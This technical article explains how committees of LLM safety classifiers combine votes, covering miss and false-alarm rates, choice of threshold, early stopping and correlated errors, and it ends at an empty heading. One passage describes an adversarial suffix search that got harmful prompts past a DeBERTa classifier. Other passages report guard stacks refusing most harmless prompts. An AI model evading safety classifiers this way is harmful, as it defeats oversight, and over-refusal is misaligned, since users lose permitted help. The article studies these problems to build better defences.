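# Combining different safety classifiers by vote: thresholds, leave-one-out tests and comparison with the best single classifier

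## Safety classifiers, their two kinds of error, and what a committee is

A safety classifier is a program that reads text, or a record of actions, and labels it safe or unsafe. Companies use these classifiers with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes separate classifiers for input and output as standard for the most advanced models.

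Every classifier makes mistakes, so a developer may run several on the same item and count their verdicts. The group is called a committee, and each classifier in it is a member. A verdict of "unsafe", from one member or from the whole committee, is called a flag. The benefit of counting verdicts depends on the mistakes the members make.

### What goes in and what comes out

The item a classifier judges can be a user's prompt, the model's response, or both together. Screening only the prompt means no answer has to be generated first, but an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful reply, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out. For agents, which act through software tools, the item is longer. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) formally defines a classifier that receives the agent's task and the steps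 taken so far, and returns whether the execution is safe. Many classifiers also name the category of harm.

Four kinds of safety classifier are in common use. One is the guard model, an LLM that its developers have trained further on examples labelled safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard established the design in 2023. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), Llama Guard takes a list of hazards in its prompt and returns a judgment of safe or unsafe, along with the categories violated. Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard do much the same job. *TRACE* (2026) lists 13,997 training examples for the first Llama Guard, 10,500 for ShieldGemma and 86,759 for WildGuard, each built on a different base model.

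A general-purpose LLM can act as a safety classifier without further training if it is given a written instruction. Artificial Analysis prompted two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models to return a label of safe or unsafe in a fixed format. Some guard models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, have safety training but take the policy as text at run time, so an operator can change the policy without retraining the model.

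A probe is a small classifier that takes the monitored model's activations as input rather than text. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). Because the model computes them anyway, a probe needs little extra compute. The linear probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) turn a weighted sum of activations into a score between 0 and 1, and average it over neighbouring tokens so that one extreme value cannot cause a whole reply to be flagged.

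The last and oldest kind consists of rules, such as a list of forbidden phrases, and statistical filters. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is, and blocks very improbable texts. In *SoK*, a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safety training), Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note that this works only against attacks that append unreadable strings of characters. A filter this narrow would be a poor sole defence, but it might still be useful in a committee.

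### Misses, false alarms and precision

A classifier can let an unsafe item pass, which is a false negative or miss, or flag a safe one, which is a false positive or false alarm. The counts that *CourtGuard* (2026) reports for WildGuard on one benchmark of 850 items show both:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 325 | 20 (misses) | 345 |
| Truly safe | 78 (false alarms) | 427 | 505 |
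| Total | 403 | 447 | 850 |

The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of unsafe items that the classifier does not flag, here 20 of 345, or 5.8%. Many papers report its complement, recall, which is 94.2% here. The false positive rate, or false alarm rate, is the share of safe items that the classifier flags, here 78 of 505, or 15.4%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, here 325 of 403, or 80.6%.

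Precision depends on how common unsafe items are, while the other two rates do not, as long as the items themselves stay similar. About 40% of the items in the table are unsafe. In ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts to a chatbot, Artificial Analysis puts the share at roughly 7%. If WildGuard kept the same two error rates there, then out of 1,000 prompts it would flag 66 of the 70 toxic ones and 144 of the 930 harmless ones. Its precision would fall to 31% solely because unsafe items are rarer.

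A single summary figure can obscure which kind of error a classifier makes. On the same 850 items, ShieldGemma 9B raised false alarms on 14.1% of the safe ones, nearly WildGuard's rate, and caught only 12 of the 345 unsafe ones. Its overall accuracy was 52.5% because most of the items were safe and it correctly classified most of those. The set-up may explain part of this result, since *CourtGuard* used its own prompt template for ShieldGemma. The F1 score, which many benchmarks put first, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a low value doesn't show which kind of error caused it.

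Most classifiers compute a score and flag an input when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but raises false alarms. The pair of rates at a given threshold is the classifier's operating point. A fair comparison of two classifiers holds one of the rates fixed. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) did this by setting thresholds to flag at most 5% of benign agent sessions in a validation set. With those thresholds, the paper's probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test data, and a general LLM, Kimi K3, reading the text detected 72.7%. The paper measured false alarms by whole session and detections by passage, so the 5% limit and the probe's 6.9% miss rate are not strictly an operating point.

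A classifier's operating point also depends on the data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a probe threshold chosen on one dataset did not suit another, and that on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

### Why classifiers disagree

In the table above, "truly" means according to the definition of harm used to label the items. A classifier trained under a different definition will be counted as wrong where the two disagree. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that definitions have changed even within the Llama Guard family, from an early list of six harm categories to one of thirteen.

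The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows how much a classifier's score depends on how strict the benchmark's policy is. On Aegis, which has a strict policy, WildGuard has an F1 of 89.4 and ShieldGemma 9B has 70.3. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation benchmark, WildGuard has 72.1 and ShieldGemma has 82.1. Qwen's guard model has a third label, "controversial", which an operator can count as safe or unsafe without changing the model. Counting it as unsafe gives the 8-billion-parameter version an F1 of 91.4 on Aegis and 68.9 on ToxicChat, while counting it as safe gives 76.0 and 82.8.

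General-purpose models prompted to act as classifiers also differ in strictness. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), three of them judged the same 1,271 proposed rewordings of instructions for computer-using agents. OpenAI's o4-mini rated 92.0% of them benign, compared with 79.9% for GPT-5 and 32.8% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku.

Legal text gives the widest spread. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 classifiers on more than 100,000 items drawn from published policies in eight domains, law among them. For each rule they had a model with weak safety training write an item that breaks it, and then produced a safe twin on the same topic that complies. These are some of the results on rules from the American Bar Association:

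| Classifier | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.139 | 0.896 |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 0.252 | 0.135 |
| WildGuard | 0.365 | 0.013 |
| LLM Guard (prompted GPT-4o) | 0.430 | 0.000 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 1.000 | 0.000 |

On law, Llama Guard 2 misses the fewest unsafe items, but it flags safe items slightly more often than unsafe ones (89.6% against 86.1%), so its flags are almost no evidence that an item is unsafe. Its false alarm rate ranges from 87.5% to 100% across the seven legal sources. Its F1 on law is 62.2, lower than the 66.7 it would score by flagging every item in a set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones. On cybersecurity its F1 is 88.0. The safe twins are deliberately hard, so a false alarm rate near 90% should not be expected on everyday legal questions, but the other classifiers were tested on the same twins.

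A false alarm rate is meaningful only alongside the miss rate, because a classifier that flags nothing raises no false alarms. ShieldGemma 9B has a false alarm rate of 0.000 on all seven legal sources, but it caught none of the unsafe items under the Bar Association's rules and at most 7.3% under any other source. The most likely reason is that its policy covers dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, which have little to do with forged filings. LLM Guard also has a false alarm rate of zero, but it caught 57% of the unsafe items.

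### From one classifier to a committee

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) used a committee of three classifiers, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma 2B and WildGuard, to measure the safety of LLM responses. They put 346 harmful questions to five open LLMs, with and without Wikipedia documents to draw on, and counted a response as unsafe when at least two of the three classifiers flagged it. This is a k-of-n rule with k = 2 and n = 3. The committee flags an item when at least k of its n members do, and every vote has the same weight. Changing k moves the committee's operating point much as changing the threshold moves a single classifier's.

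The members flagged different things. For responses about financial crimes, Llama Guard flagged 17.2%, WildGuard 23.0% and ShieldGemma 0.8%. For chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged the most, 33.0%, about twice Llama Guard's share. The committee flagged 15.8% of the financial-crime responses. Because ShieldGemma flagged so few of these, the two-of-three rule in effect required both Llama Guard and WildGuard to flag a response. If a member instead flagged almost everything, as Llama Guard 2 does on legal text, a flag from either of the other two would in effect be enough.

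A committee of different models differs from several runs of one model. LLMs choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different verdicts on the same item. A majority vote over repeated runs reduces this variation, but it cannot add a category that the model's policy lacks. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the responses about fraud and scams, and there is no reason to think that three runs of it would find the rest. Machine-learning research similarly distinguishes between homogeneous and heterogeneous ensembles. The homogeneous ensemble in *BPE* (2026) consists of 40 decision trees with identical settings, each fitted to a different resample of the same data.

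Committee members can be alike to different degrees, though. The Qwen Team labeled its training data by a vote among several versions of its own Qwen models, and the vote reached an F1 above 0.9 against human labels. NVIDIA's two Aegis guards, Defensive and Permissive, are both fine-tuned from Llama Guard on the same dataset, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). They have different operating points, but members that share a base model and training data may well share mistakes too.

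Counting verdicts also differs from averaging scores. Suppose three members give an item scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, each with a threshold of 0.5. Only one member flags it, so a two-of-three vote lets it pass, while the average, 0.57, is over the threshold. With scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the vote flags the item but the average, 0.43, is under the threshold. Averaging keeps information about how confident each member is. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* combines its three judges this way, on a scale from 0 to 100. But averaging assumes that a 0.6 from one member means the same as a 0.6 from another. Kang and colleagues decided against score-based measures because several commercial classifiers provide no score, and because they saw no clear evidence that the probabilities inside guard models are calibrated, meaning that they match how often items are actually unsafe. A vote needs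 only the labels, which is its main practical advantage when one member is a probe, another a prompted LLM and a third a rule.

The votes can also be weighted unequally. *Opir* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's first Aegis paper proposed an "online no-regret" ensemble, a kind of method that adjusts each expert's weight as evidence of its performance comes in. An equal vote can't adjust in this way, but it avoids the risk of fitting the weights badly.

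A committee's gain in accuracy is harder to see from its own output. Across all subjects, the vote in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's study flagged 17.4% of responses, between Llama Guard's 14.1% and WildGuard's 19.6%. Agreement between members, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the pairs that include ShieldGemma. They do not report how often the vote was wrong against human labels of harm, so readers cannot tell whether the committee was more accurate than WildGuard alone.

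Anyone paying for several classifiers needs to know whether the committee's vote reduces misses, false alarms, or both, compared with running its best member alone. The best member is the strongest single classifier by a criterion fixed before the comparison, such as the lowest miss rate at an agreed false alarm rate.

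## How the number of votes required trades missed harm against false alarms

An operator can change k, the number of flags a committee of n classifiers needs to flag an item, without changing the classifiers themselves. At k = 1, the any-vote rule, one flag is enough. A majority rule requires flags from more than half the classifiers, such as three of five, and a supermajority rule requires a fixed higher number, such as four of five. At k = n, unanimity, a single "safe" vote clears the item.

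Raising k, the number of votes required, can remove items from the set the committee flags but never add any. An item with at least four votes also has at least three, so a 3-of-5 rule flags everything that a 4-of-5 rule does. Raising k therefore never lowers the committee's miss rate and never raises its false alarm rate. This holds for any set of members, but how much the two rates change at each step depends on the members' error rates.

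### The formula and a worked example

Suppose each of n members flags a certain kind of item with the same probability p, and suppose their errors are independent, so that one member's mistake on an item makes another's neither more nor less likely. The probability that at least k of them flag the item is then a binomial sum:

$$Q_k(p)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly j members flag the item. It equals the number of ways to pick j members out of n, times the chance that those j flag it and the others don't. For safe items, p is a member's false alarm rate and the sum is the committee's false alarm rate. For unsafe items, p is one minus a member's miss rate, and the committee's miss rate is one minus the sum.

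Engineers use the same formula for networks of sensors. If the sensors are identical and independent, the number of "yes" votes contains all the information in the votes, and *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013) gives the k-of-n rule as the best way to combine them.

Suppose five members each miss 20% of unsafe items and falsely flag 10% of safe ones. At k = 3, the chance that exactly three of them flag a safe item is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Adding the much smaller chances of four and five flags brings the total to 0.86%. The last column of the table shows precision when 1% of items are unsafe.

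| Flags needed | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 20% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.03% | 41.0% | 2.4% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.67% | 8.1% | 11% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.86% | 53% |
| 4 of 5 | 26.3% | 0.05% | 94% |
| 5 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.001% | 99.7% |

Requiring two or three of the five votes produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single member. If one vote is enough, the committee misses almost no harmful items but flags four in ten safe ones. A four-vote rule reduces false alarms but misses 26.3% of harmful items, compared with 20% for a single member.

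The precision column makes the supermajority look better than it is, because precision doesn't count missed items. Out of 10,000 items, 100 of them unsafe, one member alone catches 80 and raises 990 false alarms. The majority catches 94 and raises 85. The supermajority catches 74 and raises about 5, which gives it a precision of 94%. Compared with the majority, it misses 20 more unsafe items and avoids about 80 false alarms. That may be a good trade for a team whose reviewers are overwhelmed, but a bad one for a filter meant to keep users from getting instructions for a weapon.

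Intermediate thresholds do well because the required share of votes, k/n, lies between the rates at which members flag safe items (10% here) and unsafe items (80%). *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026), which takes votes from the layers of a single model to detect malicious instructions hidden in its input, uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the committee's false alarm rate. When k/n is above a member's false alarm rate β, the committee's rate is at most exp(−2n(k/n − β)²), a bound that shrinks exponentially as members are added at a fixed k/n. The same argument applies to misses when k/n is below the members' detection rate. The bound is loose for small committees; for three of five it gives 8.2%, nearly ten times the exact figure. It also assumes that votes are approximately independent, which is doubtful for layers of one model.

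Adding members without raising k lowers the required share of votes. With ten members at the same 10% false-alarm rate, the any-vote rule would flag 65% of safe items, and with enough members it would flag nearly everything. A unanimity rule would flag fewer items as members are added, eventually almost none.

If members have different rates, the binomial formula no longer applies. The committee's rate is then the sum, over every group of k or more members, of the probability that exactly that group flags the item. For two of three this comes to

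p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

Three members with false alarm rates of 2%, 10% and 30% give the committee a false alarm rate of 3.7%. Putting their average, 14%, into the binomial formula would wrongly give 5.3%. For larger committees, a program can calculate the rate by adding members one at a time and updating the probability of each vote count. Weaker members can also outvote a strong one, so a committee of unequal members isn't necessarily better than its best member.

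Real members also share mistakes, so the gains are smaller than the table suggests, but measured votes show the same trade-off. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), six judging methods, all running on GPT-5-mini, voted on whether an agent had completed its task on a phone. Requiring three votes to count a task as a success gave a precision of 90.0% and a recall of 93.3%. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%.

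A majority vote can also reduce both kinds of error at once in practice. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared a majority vote of three LLMs with single models on content that might break a platform's rules. The vote had higher recall and a lower false alarm rate than using a single model. In one of the two policy areas, it matched the lowest false alarm rate among its members and caught more violations than either of the two members with low false alarm rates.

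### A supermajority to flag and a supermajority to clear

An operator can require a supermajority to clear an item or to flag it, and the two rules have opposite effects. If a committee of five needs four "safe" votes to clear an item, two flags are enough to stop it. In general, needing m of n safe votes to clear an item is the same as flagging it at n − m + 1 flags. A policy that says only that "four of five must agree" could mean either rule, and in the worked example the miss rate is 0.67% if four votes are needed to clear an item and 26.3% if four are needed to flag it.

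*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studied juries of LLMs that accept a generated database query only if every juror approves it. If a vote against the query counts as a flag, this is the any-vote rule, the extreme case in which a single flag is enough to reject the query.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found a case where a low threshold for rejection was needed. They had 14 LLMs judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback on four "invalid" votes out of 14 raised this to 30.9%, and the committee still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Lowering the threshold helped, but it couldn't make up for judges that rarely vote "invalid". Jain and colleagues also needed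 human labels to find that four was the best number.

They compared this "minority veto" with a supermajority of 10 "valid" votes out of 14 and called the two conceptually equivalent. The exact counterpart of four rejections is eleven approvals, but the handling of missing votes mattered more. About 9.7% of the judges' outputs had no usable label. A veto counts a missing vote as no objection, while a supermajority rule counts it as a refusal to accept, so under the supermajority rule faulty outputs caused valid feedback to be labeled invalid.

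A committee of safety classifiers faces the same choice between missed harm and false alarms whenever a member times out. Suppose one of five classifiers fails to answer, one flags the item and three label it safe. A rule that blocks items with at least two flags lets this one through, while a rule that clears items with at least four safe votes holds it back. The two rules give the same result when all five classifiers vote, so an operator has to decide separately whether a missing vote counts as a flag.

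### Choosing k from the costs of the two errors

The best voting threshold depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, and on how common unsafe items are, so a majority is a natural default but not necessarily the best choice. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive the best number of votes to require, k, for committees that approve proposals. The same derivation works for votes to flag items once the labels are swapped.

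Moving from k to k + 1 changes the verdict only on items with exactly k flags. The committee stops flagging them, which saves the cost of the safe ones among them and adds the cost of the unsafe ones. It is worth raising the threshold as long as the saving is larger. For equal, independent members, the best k is therefore the smallest one for which

An item that gets k flags should be treated as unsafe when P(k flags | unsafe) / P(k flags | safe) ≥ (share safe × weight given to a false alarm) / (share unsafe × weight given to a miss).

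The left side measures how strongly k flags indicate that an item is unsafe. In the five-member example it is 0.02 for one flag, 0.70 for two, 25 for three and 910 for four. Changing one vote from "safe" to a flag multiplies it by 36. If 1% of items are unsafe and a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the right side is 99/20, or about 5. Three is the smallest number of flags that exceeds this, so requiring a majority is best.

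The same calculation gives the best threshold for every cost ratio, again with 1% of items unsafe:

| Cost of one miss, in false alarms | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.11 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.11 to 3.9 | 4 of 5 |
| 3.9 to 141 | 3 of 5 |
| 141 to about 5,070 | 2 of 5 |
| More than about 5,070 | 1 of 5 |

The ranges are wide, so an operator doesn't need to know exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Anyone who thinks a miss is between 10 and 100 times as bad would choose the same rule. A 4-of-5 rule makes sense only if a miss is less than about four times as bad as a false alarm. That is hard to defend for serious harm, but quite possible when the flags go to a small team looking for product faults.

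The best threshold depends on the share of items that are unsafe. If 7% are unsafe, roughly the share in ToxicChat, two flags become the better threshold once a miss does more than 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. A committee tuned on a test set that is half unsafe will probably have too low a threshold for ordinary traffic.

For unequal members, or members whose mistakes are correlated, Li and Hai skip the ratio and compute the expected loss for every k from 1 to n. They tested this on 174,384 votes by 28 language models checking facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and the truthfulness of answers. They estimated the models' error rates on half of the items and measured losses on the other half, with the relative weight of the two errors ranging from a quarter to four. On their scale, the average loss was 60.25 for majority voting, 52.50 when they chose k from the costs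 but treated the members as independent, and 50.77 when they also took correlation into account. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from choosing k from the costs instead of using a majority by default. None of the four tasks was safety classification, but the calculation doesn't depend on the subject.

Radio engineers choose k, the number of votes required, in the same way when several receivers vote on whether a channel is in use. *Unified Analysis of Cooperative Spectrum Sensing over Composite and Generalized Fading Channels* (2015) weighted misses and false alarms by how serious each is and chose the k with the lowest weighted total. Requiring a unanimous vote gave the worst result of the rules it compared, in both channel types.

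### Stopping once the outcome is fixed

A committee of five classifiers doesn't always need all five votes to reach a verdict. Under a k-of-n rule, the verdict is settled once k members have flagged the item or n − k + 1 have called it safe. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) states this stopping rule for pass/fail tests. If three of five votes are required, voting ends after three flags or three safe votes. *EMS* (2026), a method for majority votes among AI agents, starts with just over half of the agents because a smaller group can't settle the result even if it is unanimous.

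If the classifiers run one after another and stop once the result is decided, the computation saved depends on k. Most traffic is safe, and in the worked example with five classifiers, a safe item needs on average 4.1 votes under the any-vote rule, 4.3 at k = 2, 3.3 at k = 3, 2.2 at k = 4 and 1.1 under unanimity. The thresholds that miss the least harm therefore use the most computation, because at those thresholds nearly all the classifiers must vote before an item can be cleared.

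A vote can stop early without changing the verdict, even a wrong one, once the remaining votes cannot reverse it. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) proves that no rule based only on the votes so far can stop earlier and still always return the same result as the full vote. In its tests on repeated LLM answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, the savings levelled off at 15.8% and 26.3%. Statistical rules, which stop when a reversal is merely unlikely, saved more but changed between 1 and 22 of 1,200 results. *Optimal Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers* (Kalman, 2026) describes a method that runs as few classifiers as possible while keeping disagreement with the full vote within a limit set by the operator. When safety classifiers vote, the risk is that the changed verdicts fall on close votes, where a miss is already more likely.

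The order in which members run also affects the cost. If their votes are independent, the expected cost of an any-vote rule is lowest when members run in increasing order of cost divided by the probability of a flag, according to the review *Sequential testing problem* (2025). For unanimity, cost is divided by the probability of a "safe" vote instead. With equal costs, the member that flags most often goes first under the any-vote rule and last under unanimity.

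For thresholds between any-vote and unanimity, the next member to run is one that is in both the first k of the any-vote order and the first n − k + 1 of the unanimity order. There is always at least one, because the two groups have n + 1 places for n members. After each vote, the procedure repeats with the remaining members. *The Stochastic Score Classification Problem* (2018) reviews a proof that no other strategy has a lower expected cost.

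Running classifiers in sequence saves computation but adds delay. Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard*, a component for software that routes requests to LLMs, starts all its guards at once and cancels the rest when one blocks the request or returns an error. A harmless request still has to wait for the slowest guard.

### The any-vote rule against altered prompts

An any-vote committee flags everything that any of its members flags, so it never misses more than its best-detecting member, but it also raises every member's false alarms. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, measured detection on prompts that an attacker had altered to get past one classifier, a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa.

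The attack used an automated search to find 20 tokens to append to each of 100 harmful prompts that would lower DeBERTa's score. DeBERTa then scored 49 of the prompts as safe, including two it had scored as safe before the attack. Leong compared DeBERTa's scores with those of three other classifiers. Each raised an alarm when its score differed from DeBERTa's by more than a limit, which the study had set so that about 5% of clean inputs would exceed it. A vote here therefore means that a classifier disagreed with DeBERTa, not that it directly judged the prompt unsafe.

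Text-Moderation, the best single member, caught 46 of the 49 prompts. Adding Llama Guard 3 raised the count to 48, and adding ShieldGemma as well left it at 48. The gain of two prompts is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate of Text-Moderation and Llama Guard 3 together (89.3% to 99.6%) includes the 93.9% that Text-Moderation achieved alone.

When one vote is enough to flag, the group's false alarm rate is at least that of its worst member and at most the sum of all the members' rates. If the members' false alarms are independent, the group's rate is one minus the product of each member's chance of not raising a false alarm. If each member has a 5% false alarm rate, the pair's rate is between 5% and 10%, or 9.8% under independence. For all three members, the range is 5% to 15%, and independence gives 14.3%. The third member caught nothing new, and adding it could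 not lower the false alarm rate.

A fair test would hold the joint false alarm rate fixed. To guarantee that three members stay within 5% in total, however correlated they are, each must be limited to about 1.7%, and these stricter limits would probably lose some detections. Leong did not re-tune the limits, so he describes the detection figures as an upper bound.

These bounds assume that members only vote. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) stacked seven jailbreak defences so that any one could refuse a request. When the defences were tested separately, 60% of the harmless prompts were refused by at least one defence, although five of the seven did not change the success rate of attacks. The full stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no defence refused alone. On a second sample, the corresponding figures were 90% for the separate tests and 99.5% for the stack. Two of the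 defences change the model's input, one by adding text to its instructions and the other by replacing the prompt, and together they produced refusals that neither caused alone. With members like these, the operator has to measure false alarms on the assembled system.

### Unanimous panels at MagicSchool

MagicSchool AI, which makes AI tools for schools, had the opposite problem, too many false alarms. It uses LLM judges to look for failures in its products' output, such as mishandling a student in crisis or giving away answers, and analysts review what the judges flag. By the company's count, a second judge re-examined 140,000 reported failures and did not corroborate 94% of them.

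*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel that, for most kinds of failure, runs one judge model up to five times with the same written criteria. The panel flags a response only if every run fails it. The first passing verdict ends the vote, so ordinary cases take little more than one run on average. Cases with split verdicts go into a separate record instead of the analysts' main queue.

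On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the 21 judges together had raised 4,002 flags, 24 of which marked real failures. Afterwards they raised 88, 43 of which marked real failures, so precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The judges also caught all 570 cases in a second synthetic set, which the team had written to contain severe and unmistakable failures.

Unanimity can't have caused all of this. The team also rewrote the criteria so that only clear failures counted, and chose a different judge model for some tasks. Requiring more failing runs from the same judge can only remove flags, so it doesn't explain the rise in real failures found from 24 to 43. Five of the 21 judges still run only once. One of these, which checks whether the language suits a student's grade, went from flagging 11.28% of the test cases to none. When the team kept the criteria fixed and moved three judges from one run to three,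 flags fell by about 40% on average. Rohlfs and colleagues conclude from their logs that the new criteria caused most of the change.

The precision figures also need some caution. People checked all 88 later flags by hand, but the earlier 4,002 were checked partly with fixed rules, and the team had tuned the judges on the same test cases. The severe set leaves out borderline failures, the kind a unanimous rule is most likely to miss. Rohlfs and colleagues say the rule would be wrong for front-line moderation, where a missed failure reaches a student.

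If three runs of the same model had each raised false alarms independently on 10% of cases, requiring all three to agree would have removed 99% of a single run's false alarms. The measured reduction was about 40%, which suggests that the runs mostly made the same mistakes.

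## How shared mistakes reduce the value of extra votes

MagicSchool ran one model several times. Using different classifiers instead is an attempt to avoid shared mistakes, but different classifiers share mistakes too. When most of them are wrong about the same item, voting can't correct the error.

### When two members miss the same item

Give each member an error indicator, a number that is 1 on items where the member is wrong and 0 where it is right. The error correlation, phi (φ), is the ordinary correlation between two members' indicators over the same items. It is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. If two members miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the unsafe items, the share that both miss is

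$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap if the two indicators were independent. The second is their covariance, which is the overlap beyond that amount. The formula is exact for any two classifiers because phi is defined as this covariance divided by the square root.

Two members that each miss 20% of unsafe items jointly miss 4% of them if phi is 0, 10.4% if phi is 0.4 and 20% if phi is 1. When one flag is enough, the committee misses only the items that both members miss. Adding the second member therefore removes about half of the first member's misses at a phi of 0.4, compared with four-fifths if their misses were independent.

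A designer can reduce joint misses by lowering each member's miss rate or the correlation between members' misses (phi), and lowering the miss rate often helps more. With a 20% miss rate and a phi of 0.4, the joint miss rate is 10.4%. Reducing phi to 0.3 lowers it to 8.8%, while reducing each member's miss rate to 15% instead lowers it to 7.4%.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found much the same with real models. They tested 15 open-weight language models on true and false statements and used the formula to analyse how often two models both accepted a false one. With one type of probe on the models' activations, phi averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but joint errors were only slightly less common across families, at 8.9% of false statements against 9.8%. With a second type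 of probe, phi was again lower across families, but joint errors were slightly more common, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Joint error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing a pair by family alone would be a poor way to avoid shared errors.

Phi is also hard to compare between pairs with different error rates. If one member misses 10% of unsafe items and another misses 5%, at most 5% of the items can be missed by both. Phi cannot exceed 0.69 for this pair, even if the first member misses everything the second misses. A phi of 0.6 would therefore be close to the worst case for them, but not for two members with equal miss rates, whose phi can reach 1. For this reason, Gorbett and colleagues also report phi as a fraction of the highest value that each pair's error rates allow.

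### Separate correlations for unsafe and safe items

The same formula gives the share of safe items that both members falsely flag, but with a different phi. Two classifiers may miss the same disguised requests and raise false alarms on quite different harmless ones. The two correlations also affect the committee differently. In this table, each of two members misses 20% of unsafe items and falsely flags 10% of safe ones:

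| Rule and error | phi = 0 | phi = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| One flag is enough: misses | 4% | 10.4% |
| One flag is enough: false alarms | 19% | 15.4% |
| Both flags needed: misses | 36% | 29.6% |
| Both flags needed: false alarms | 1% | 4.6% |

Shared mistakes reduce both the benefits and the drawbacks of each voting rule. An operator who flags an item on a single vote wants classifiers that miss different unsafe items but falsely flag the same safe ones. An operator who requires a unanimous vote wants classifiers that miss the same unsafe items but falsely flag different safe ones.

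A single phi over all items can make two members' mistakes look more or less related than they are. Suppose two members each miss 40% of unsafe items and falsely flag 2% of safe ones, with independent mistakes within each group. On a test set that is half unsafe, their pooled phi is 0.22, only because both make more mistakes on unsafe items. Now suppose one member misses 5% and falsely flags 30%, while the other misses 30% and falsely flags 5%, again with independent mistakes within each group. Their pooled phi is −0.11, which makes the pair look unusually diverse only because one member is stricter than the other. A pooled phi from ordinary traffic may also contain almost no information about shared misses, because nearly all the items are safe.

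Medical statisticians already make this separation. *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods* defines one correlation between two diagnostic tests among people with the disease and another among people without it. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a bowel infection in sheep, uses two such correlations to calculate the accuracy of a pair of tests when one positive result is enough and when both must be positive.

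### The effective number of votes

For more than two members, a common summary is the effective number of votes. It comes from survey sampling, where people from the same neighbourhood often give similar answers, so that a thousand interviews may contain the information of a few hundred. If n votes have equal variance and an average pairwise correlation φ̄, the variance of their mean is 1 + (n − 1)φ̄ times what it would be for independent votes. Dividing n by this factor gives the number of independent votes whose mean would vary as much:

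$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\phi}$$

As n grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/φ̄ but never exceeds it. At an average phi of 0.4, three members are worth 1.67 votes, five are worth 1.92 and nine are worth 2.14, and the limit is 2.5. At an average phi of 0.1, five members are worth 3.57 votes and the limit is 10. These limits assume that new members are as correlated with the committee as the existing ones, so adding a very different classifier could raise them.

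Correlation at this level can greatly affect error rates. If the five members in the earlier worked example all gave one shared verdict on a random 40% of unsafe items and voted independently on the rest, phi would be 0.4. A majority would then miss 11.5% of unsafe items instead of 5.8%, and the any-vote rule would miss 8% instead of 0.03%. The any-vote rule's miss rate rises most because the rule misses an unsafe item only when every member does, which is very rare when members vote independently.

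### Nine judges worth about two votes

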